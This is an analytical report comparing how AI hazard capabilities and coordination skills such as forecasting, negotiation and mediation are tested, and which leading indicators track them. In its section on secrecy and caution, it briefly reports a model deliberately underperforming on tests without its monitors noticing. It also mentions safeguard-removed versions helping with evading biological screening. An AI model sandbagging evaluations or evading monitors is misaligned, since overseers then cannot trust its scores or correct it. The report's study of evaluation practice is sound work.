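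Passing a human baseline also matters differently for dangerous capabilities than for coordination skills. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of working, 50 attempts give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. A treaty that needs every party's consent fails if one party refuses. If each of 50 governments has an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all accept is only 8 percent.

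Each side therefore needs a different part of the success curve. With METR's typical slope, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent success would succeed 5 percent of the time on tasks of about 60 hours and 95 percent of the time on tasks of about four minutes. An attacker who can tolerate failure might use it for the 60-hour tasks. A mediator who would lose the parties' trust after one bad mistake could rely on it only for the four-minute ones. These figures are rough, because METR does not fit the two ends of the curve separately. But they show how a single score can understate a danger and overstate the same model's usefulness to a negotiator.

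The contrast has limits. Attempts at harm are rarely independent, since a failed break-in can lead defenders to fix the weakness the next attempt would have used. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, all of which have to work. Mediators can revise a rejected draft, and they can start with a few willing governments instead of 50. People can also check an AI system's proposals before sharing them, so a tool whose drafts are good only one time in five may still save a delegation work.

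The relevant human baseline also differs between dangerous capabilities and coordination skills. Someone planning an attack often cannot hire an expert, so AI is dangerous once it adds enough to what they could do alone, even if it is worse than a professional. Governments and companies can hire professional negotiators and mediators, so AI has to match those people, work alongside them or cost much less. For negotiation and mediation, the professional cells therefore matter more than the novice ones, although only the novice cells have dates and the professional ones are untested. The novice baseline matters more where no professional would otherwise take part, as with Walmart's small suppliers, or where the group is too large for a professional to handle, such as a thousand residents trying to agree on a statement.

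## Which abilities are tested, and by whom

Companies and governments put most of their testing effort into dangerous capabilities. Developers test new models for skills in biology, hacking and autonomous action before major releases, and government institutes test the same abilities themselves. Nonprofits, universities and think tanks do most of the testing for coordination skills, usually with fewer people and later access to models. This helps explain why so many coordination tests lack human baselines, and it biases the existing results.

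### Counting the tests

Developers usually report their tests of a new model in a system card. The table counts the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It counts each separately named test once if the test measures how well the model performs in one of the seven abilities or in persuasion. Tests of AI research and of evading oversight count as autonomous action. The table excludes tests of refusals and safeguards, as well as general tests of coding, mathematics or office work.

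The other columns show whether each organisation assesses a category that includes the ability. Their sources are OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s list of test domains.

| Ability | Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Category for GPT-6.2 | Category for Gemini 3 Pro | AISI test domain |
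|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, with chemistry | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous action | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting | 0 | No | No | No |
| Negotiation | 0 | No | No | No |
| Mediation | 0 | No | No | No |
| Strategic judgement | 0 | No | No | No |

By this rule, Anthropic's card has 17 tests of hazards, including persuasion, and none of coordination skills. The November card for the next Claude models has a similar structure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that card's sections on biology, hacking and influence campaigns.

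The imbalance exists partly because system cards are largely meant to report risks. But Anthropic also has a 40-page chapter on useful abilities, with more than 30 named tests, from legal work to reading charts. None of the tests' headings mentions forecasting, negotiation or mediation. Six of the tests concern the life sciences, so a looser counting rule would raise the biology count to 13.

A looser rule would also include a little more on coordination. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous Claude models included Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. That could count as a test of strategic judgement, but the difference between the two groups would still be large.

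### Coordination skills treated as hazards

Developers test some coordination skills when an attacker could use them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. This is a forecasting test, but it belongs to the biology section because a model that predicts experiments well could help researchers choose which ones to run.

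Anthropic has also assessed strategic judgement indirectly, by watching experts plan attacks with Mythos 5.1's help. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, citing "poor strategic judgment" as one reason.

Bio-Probe also avoids a common problem with forecasting tests, that a developer can't wait months for events to happen before it releases a model. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 but not yet shared publicly, so the answers already existed but the model was unlikely to have seen them. Researchers could use confidential settlements to test forecasts about disputes in a similar way, if the parties agreed. They would need more cases than OpenAI had, because a score of about 70 percent on 21 yes-or-no questions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

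### The people and the money

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and says its funding is substantial but gives no figure. In its first two years it studied more than 30 leading systems. Developers also share unreleased models with outside specialists. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its biology testers got access to that model 22 days before the public, and their access included a version without biological safeguards. They found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request.

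The published figures for coordination research are much smaller. Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme offers bot makers about $175,000 in prizes a year, mostly through three tournaments worth $50,000 each. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, almost 11 times that amount. The tournaments cost more than the prizes alone, because Metaculus also pays staff and Pro forecasters.

Seven people wrote the nuclear policy benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI. Two of its experts drafted all 151 scenarios, according to Jensen and colleagues. University teams studying negotiation and mediation have mostly used public models, some of them small or old. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains the longest-running comparison of AI models with superforecasters, but its human data still come from a single day in 2024.

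The split between institutions has exceptions, since large developers have funded some of the best-known work on coordination. Meta built Cicero, and Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine. But both were research projects on specialised systems, and neither led to a routine test of whether each new general-purpose model negotiates or mediates better than the last.

### Why testers concentrate on hazards

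Laws and official codes are one reason developers test for dangerous capabilities. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act also imposes safety duties on them. In January 2026, METR published a guide for AI company staff that covers these rules and an Illinois measure. Anthropic's compliance framework sets out how it meets the Californian and European requirements. None of these rules calls for testing how well AI systems mediate.

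Much of the testing began before California or New York passed these laws, so the laws cannot be its original cause. They mostly made existing practice harder to abandon. AISI began evaluating models in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024.

Clear threat models probably explain more. A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what they lack. One of Anthropic's describes a person with basic technical training who wants to make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. Testers can use this to decide whom to recruit and which steps to study. If the results lead Anthropic to think the model may give such a person enough help, it adds safeguards. OpenAI also attaches thresholds to its categories. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had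 released to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with more monitoring. By contrast, no company has to consider a model's skill at settling disputes when deciding whether to release it.

Automatic scoring makes testing cheaper, which favours tests of hacking over tests of strategic judgement, but this only partly explains the pattern. A program can also score forecasts and simple negotiations, yet neither appears in the tally. Meanwhile, two of Anthropic's seven biology and chemistry tests rely on people. In one, five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on plans to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and independent experts graded the plans.

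### Persuasion

Persuasion is a social skill, like negotiation, but testers have studied it much more thoroughly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. No published mediation trial has both compared AI with professionals and put real money at stake.

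The experiments also differ in size. An earlier set of persuasion experiments that AISI published in *Science* had nearly 77,000 participants. The Habermas Machine experiments had 5,734, and the jersey dispute experiment had 164 sellers.

Persuasion gets this attention largely because institutions consider it dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* that September, and the current version still treats manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's three categories for GPT-6.2 do not include it, so developers disagree about whether it needs a separate threshold.

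Ease of measurement also affects which abilities are tested. To measure persuasion, a researcher can ask one person's opinion before and after a conversation, whereas a test of mediation needs at least two people at once, and any agreement they reach may fail months later. But the Hackenburg study shows that institutions will recruit professionals and pay for experiments with people when they want to understand a social skill. The same researchers could ask an AI system to find terms that two opponents would both accept, and compare its results with a professional mediator's.

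The one persuasion test in the tally may not measure the skill well. In it, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards planned and ran influence campaigns aimed at simulated people. Its score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and simulated targets may not respond as people do.

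### How unequal effort understates coordination skills

Tests of coordination often use weaker elicitation. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only for models that are already strong. If other coordination skills respond the same way, a test with a plain prompt could make a skill seem to arrive about nine months late, which is longer than the gap between several of the baseline crossings.

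The limits on computing differ too. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens for each answer, including the model's reasoning. AISI allowed up to 50 million, or 5,000 times as many, for each attempt at an expert hacking task. The ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, because a multiple-choice question needs far less text than a hacking task. But a government adviser would spend much longer on a nuclear crisis than the benchmark allows a model.

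This bias affects forecasting less. Prize money attracts bot makers who build elaborate scaffolds, while AISI uses a simple scaffold to estimate hacking time horizons. Elicitation may even have favoured forecasting, a coordination skill, over hacking.

The number of tests also affects the date of the first crossing. Suppose a model has an independent 20 percent chance of beating experts on each test. With seven tests, its chance of beating them on at least one is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79 percent. Real tests of the same ability are not independent, so the effect would be smaller. Still, an ability with many tests will tend to have an earlier first crossing than an equally advanced ability with one, even if everyone elicits the model's best performance.

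### How secrecy and caution distort the record on hazards

The public record on hazards may be inaccurate even with more testing. AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are realistic. It also says it may generally underestimate models' capabilities.

A model's own behavior can lower its scores. For several biology tests, Anthropic used versions with safeguards removed because ordinary versions tended to refuse, but even the modified versions occasionally refused or performed badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to do this, so the result does not show that its real scores were false.

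Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but acknowledges that it is hard to be sure. Like the ratings of 2025, this one is a precaution and does not prove the danger. The experts who worked with the model disagreed about it. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero out of four.

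Small changes in a test can also alter a ranking. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and both models scored far above the experts' 0.221. The test is therefore evidence that models beat experts on these questions, but it cannot show which of two recent models is slightly more dangerous.

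### The case for unequal effort

There are good reasons to test hazards more than coordination skills. Overlooking a model's ability to help with a biological weapon could kill many people, while overlooking its skill at mediation delays some benefits, and companies that sell mediation tools have a reason to discover that skill later. Hazard tests also need things that few outsiders have, such as models without safeguards and knowledge of real weapons, so AISI and the developers can do work that universities cannot.

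A rough calculation shows how much a hazard test can be worth. The forecasters surveyed about the Active Site trial put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. Suppose a trial has a 1 percent chance of leading to safeguards that cut this risk by a tenth. Counting each outbreak as a loss of $1 trillion, the average saving is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.003 × $1 trillion = $3 million

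This is more than the $1.9 million that the trial cost, even with only a small chance of changing anything.

The argument supports spending more on hazards, but not spending almost nothing on coordination. Researchers usually learn less from additional tests of an ability than from the first good one. Anthropic plans to drop one of its seven biology and chemistry tests, on designing DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. No one has yet compared AI mediation with professional mediation. Assuming $1,000 per dispute, including professional mediators' fees, a trial with two groups of 340 disputes each, the size the jersey experiment would have needed, would cost $680,000. That is a little over a third of the cost of the Active Site trial.

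## Signs that would show which side is ahead

A baseline crossing shows what AI could already do at the time of the test. Governments that need months or years to prepare also need leading indicators, measurements that change before the outcome does. Researchers have published several since 2025, and enough time has passed to check how well they worked.

### What an indicator has to do

A leading indicator has to change early enough for someone to act on it. If a ministry needs 12 months to set up a laboratory inspection scheme, an accurate warning 9 months ahead comes too late.

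A useful sign also has to measure coordination skills and dangerous capabilities on a similar scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Time is a safer unit because researchers can ask in either field how many months one group of models trails another.

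Companies train for tests that customers and governments watch, so an indicator should be hard to raise without improving the ability it measures. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only six tasks in METR's original time-horizon test took people between two and four hours, that most of these were hacking contests, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A developer could have raised its model's time horizon by training on similar contests, without making the model better at other software work.

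Finally, someone has to decide in advance what will happen if a measurement reaches a given level. OpenAI and Anthropic do this for dangerous capabilities by requiring extra safeguards at a set threshold. Without such a rule, officials can argue about what a worrying result means instead of acting on it.

### How earlier signs turned out

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best language models' scores on ForecastBench and projected that the models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central date. The projection did better than the forecaster Nate Silver, who had recently guessed 10 to 15 years, though the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed one or two.

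An interval of 25 months is still too wide for most planning. The best model was 0.020 Brier points behind, and models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. Closing the gap would have taken 20 months at 0.012 points a year and 12 months at 0.020. A small error in the estimated pace therefore moves the date by many months.

The projection for market questions was less stable, moving from March 2026 to August 2026 when Bastani and colleagues updated it in January. Models had been copying the market prices in their prompts, which hid some of their progress. They improved by 0.015 points a year with the prices and 0.036 without them. It is therefore better to watch the version of a test that models can't pass by copying.

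*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported parity much earlier, in November 2025. Its system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions. A government that accepted such claims would have gained eight months, but it would also have accepted weaker ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that some parity claims rest on questions whose answers were already known. The first claim of a crossing is therefore a good reason to pay for an independent test, but not to change policy.

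Metaculus's comparison of bots and Pros gave no warning that the gap was about to narrow. The bots showed no improvement up to mid-2025, then almost caught up by spring 2026. The 95 percent intervals for the first four seasons' scores were each 17 to 21 points wide, which could have hidden an improvement of several points. The published series has no score for the second half of 2025, when much of the change may have happened.

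In the same tournaments, the rank of Metaculus's best plain bot did change, from second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that models have made clearly better use of scaffolds since then. The drop is easy to pick out as a sign in hindsight, but nobody seems to have treated it as a warning at the time. Still, the lead of scaffolded systems over plain ones is worth tracking, because it can grow while the models themselves stay the same.

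The hacking trend failed in a different way. AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time barely changed when any one model was left out, yet by April Claude Mythos Preview was far above the trend. Leaving out a model can show whether it distorts the curve, but not whether the next model will follow it. AISI itself says the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. A trend is more useful for deciding when to test next than for predicting when a danger will arrive. AISI also got stronger results from a later version of Mythos Preview, so testing only when a company announces a new model could miss a jump.

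### What expert surveys add

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of AI forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In results from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. AI probably matched that score five months later. These forecasts now look too late, though they are not yet wrong because AI has not clearly beaten the score.

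The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, summarised this by calling superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the summary left out a passage in the full report about forecasters' disagreement over what the milestone would mean. Many superforecasters expected an early AI win because of the benchmark's design. It relies on old human forecasts and includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, which suit machines. It also tests many systems every two weeks, so one respondent expected a system to pass by chance eventually.

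Good Judgment is right that a person can expect an early win and still think it would prove little. This objection does not affect the forecast dates, which were, if anything, too late. A survey should ask separately when AI will reach a score and what reaching it would show.

LEAP also covers the software skills behind dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80 percent success, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

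The experts' forecast implied that METR's time horizons would double about every seven months. AISI calculated that they had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, a rate that would have produced a horizon of about six hours by the end of December. The experts had in effect forecast a slowdown, and extending the trend would have been more accurate.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the Active Site laboratory trial, overestimating how much AI would help beginners. People may underestimate how fast test scores rise and overestimate how much higher scores translate into help with physical work, but there are too few forecasting questions to establish a pattern.

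The panel's main advantage is that the same people can give dates for both groups of abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked about cybercrime losses and about when a major government would restrict a model's release. A matching question about treaties or mediated settlements would make the comparison more direct.

### Six candidates

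The **gap to professionals** is the easiest sign to explain, and several abilities already have figures for it. After ForecastBench adopted its new index in March 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI entry scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In August, Dominus put the superforecasters at about 75.6 and the leading AI system at 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts since March, so their score must have fallen because more questions had resolved or the scoring had changed. Either cause could also have shifted the AI scores. The gap on a given day is therefore more informative than the trend in either score.

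**Reliability across repeated runs.** Models usually complete a task occasionally before they can complete it every time, so occasional success can give early warning. Cotra reports that, of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. The first count is more useful for tracking misuse risk, and the second for deciding what work to delegate.

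Forecasts vary between runs too. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* had Claude Opus forecast each of 200 questions eight times. On 38 percent of them, the eight forecasts fell on both sides of 50 percent. The standard deviation averaged only about eight percentage points, so many of these splits were probably close calls. If the runs were independent, averaging all eight would cut that to about three points. Testers can easily repeat runs in almost any field, which makes variation between runs one of the better candidates for a sign.

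**Success in multi-party bargaining.** A test with several delegations would most directly measure the skill needed to negotiate treaties, but hardly anyone has tried to build one. Agreement gets harder as more parties join, so the test would have to compare AI and human mediators on groups of the same size.

**Adoption by negotiating bodies.** Repeated use of AI by a treaty secretariat or an arbitration service would be good evidence that negotiators find it helpful. That evidence would come late, after the body had tested the system and learned to trust it, and foreign ministries may never disclose their use. Rule changes could appear sooner, since a secretariat that sets out who must check AI-drafted text is probably preparing to use it. Announcements of pilots are weak evidence because they take little effort and a body can quietly drop the system later.

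**Time from a hazard result to a working safeguard.** This would be measured from when a test reveals a danger to when independent testers confirm that a protection works. For example, SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release, and in that time OpenAI apparently corrected the model's weak refusals of requests about evading biological screening.

The indicator has to include open cases, because the average time for completed fixes alone would make companies look faster than they are. If developers fix three hazards in two weeks each and leave seven others open after six months, that average is two weeks, although most of the hazards remain.

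**Lag of open-weight models.** Once an open model has a dangerous ability, safeguards on closed models no longer keep it from determined users. The time left for preparation is roughly

warning time = open-model lag − publication delay

For hacking, open models were four to seven months behind, and AISI published Mythos Preview's results almost at once, so nearly all of that time remained before open models would catch up. For written biology questions, AISI reported the crossing almost two years late. If open models were four to eight months behind when it happened, they had matched the result more than a year before the public heard about it.

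Coordination skills have a similar lag. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a small delegation that cannot buy a specialised system would get the same accuracy about six months later. Both lags are measured in months, so a government could compare them directly. Of the six candidate signs, this comparison and reliability are the most usable now.

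### A dashboard with a blank row

Suppose a government scores each AI ability by the highest group of people that AI has matched in a public test: 1 for novices, 2 for trained people, 3 for professionals and 4 for the best team. A statistical tie counts as a match. The government averages the scores separately for coordination skills and dangerous capabilities, leaving out any ability without a score. It allows AI systems to advise ministers in a crisis once the coordination average is at least as high as the average for dangerous capabilities.

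The table applies this to December 2026 and to a hypothetical later year in which AI has matched professional negotiators and mediators but nothing else has changed.

| Ability | December 2026 | Invented later year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 4 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 2 | 3 |
| Mediation | 1 | 3 |
| Strategic judgement | blank | blank |
| **Coordination average** | **2.33** | **3.33** |
| Biology, written questions | 3 | 3 |
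| Hacking | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomous action, checkable tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Dangerous average** | **3.00** | **3.00** |
| **AI advice in a crisis** | **No** | **Yes** |

In the later year, the government starts relying on AI's strategic judgement, the only ability in the table that nobody has measured. If its true score were x, the coordination average would be (10 + x)/4. The government's own rule requires an average of at least 3, so the decision is sound only if x is at least 2, meaning that AI judges at least as well as trained people. If AI judges like a novice, the average is 2.75 and the government should have decided against it under that rule.

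Forecasting is only part of wisdom, so the forecasting score is a poor way to fill the blank. Using it would raise the later average to 3.5. A forecaster answers questions that someone else has chosen, but a minister also needs to know which questions matter, what options exist and what is worth risking. A model could be bad at all of this and still give excellent probabilities.

There is no established measure of whether AI makes people better at difficult decisions, so people could also rely on optimism instead of evidence. In the spring LEAP survey, 58.3 percent of experts expected AI to have this effect over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9 percent of the public.

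The missing score alone could not change the answer for December 2026, because any value from 0 to 4 puts the coordination average between 1.75 and 2.75, below 3. However, nobody has tested AI against professionals in negotiation or mediation, so those two scores are minimums and even the December answer is uncertain.

A better dashboard would show the range of possible averages and give no verdict when a missing score could change it. It would drop the average for decisions that depend on one ability, because strong forecasting cannot make up for bad judgement in a crisis. It would also separate abilities that nobody has tested from those with secret results. METR did something similar when it assessed Anthropic, listing the important evidence it could not discuss.

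### What a usable judgement test would need

To score a model's decisions, testers need a world they can replay. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the game Freeciv to study causal forecasts, and the same method could work for decisions. A model would choose a policy at a saved position in the game, and testers would play out that policy and several others many times against opponents who respond. Distinguishing a policy that works 60 percent of the time from one that works 50 percent takes about 390 replays of each, which a computer can easily run.

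The score could be the share of the possible gain that the model's choice achieved:

J = (V_model − V_default) / (V_best − V_default)

V is the average result of a policy. The default policy is to carry on as before, and the best policy is the best one that any person or model found. If the default is worth 50 points, the best 70 and the model's choice 65, J is 0.75, because the model gained 15 of the 20 points available. The testers would have to state in advance what counts as a good result, since governments disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The model should be free to propose its own policy, including conditional offers, instead of choosing from a list.

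The test should also run long enough for news to arrive. According to Good Judgment, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung sharply towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. A judgement test should therefore include some alarming news that justifies changing the plan and some that doesn't. Good Judgment also wants public and private decision-makers to nominate topics for forecasting contests. That would help here too, because researchers tend to write questions that are easy to score.

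Experienced officials would supply the human baseline, working with the same information and for the same time as the models. Some should work with an AI adviser, since a government would probably use AI that way. The testers would need to use new scenarios in each round and run each model several times.

None of this would show that skill in the game carries over to real policy. One way to check is to have students play too. If experienced officials do no better than the students, the game probably measures general game-playing skill rather than policy skill. Another check is whether the models that do well in the game also write the policy memos that officials rate best in blind grading. Until a test passes checks like these, its score should not fill the blank row.
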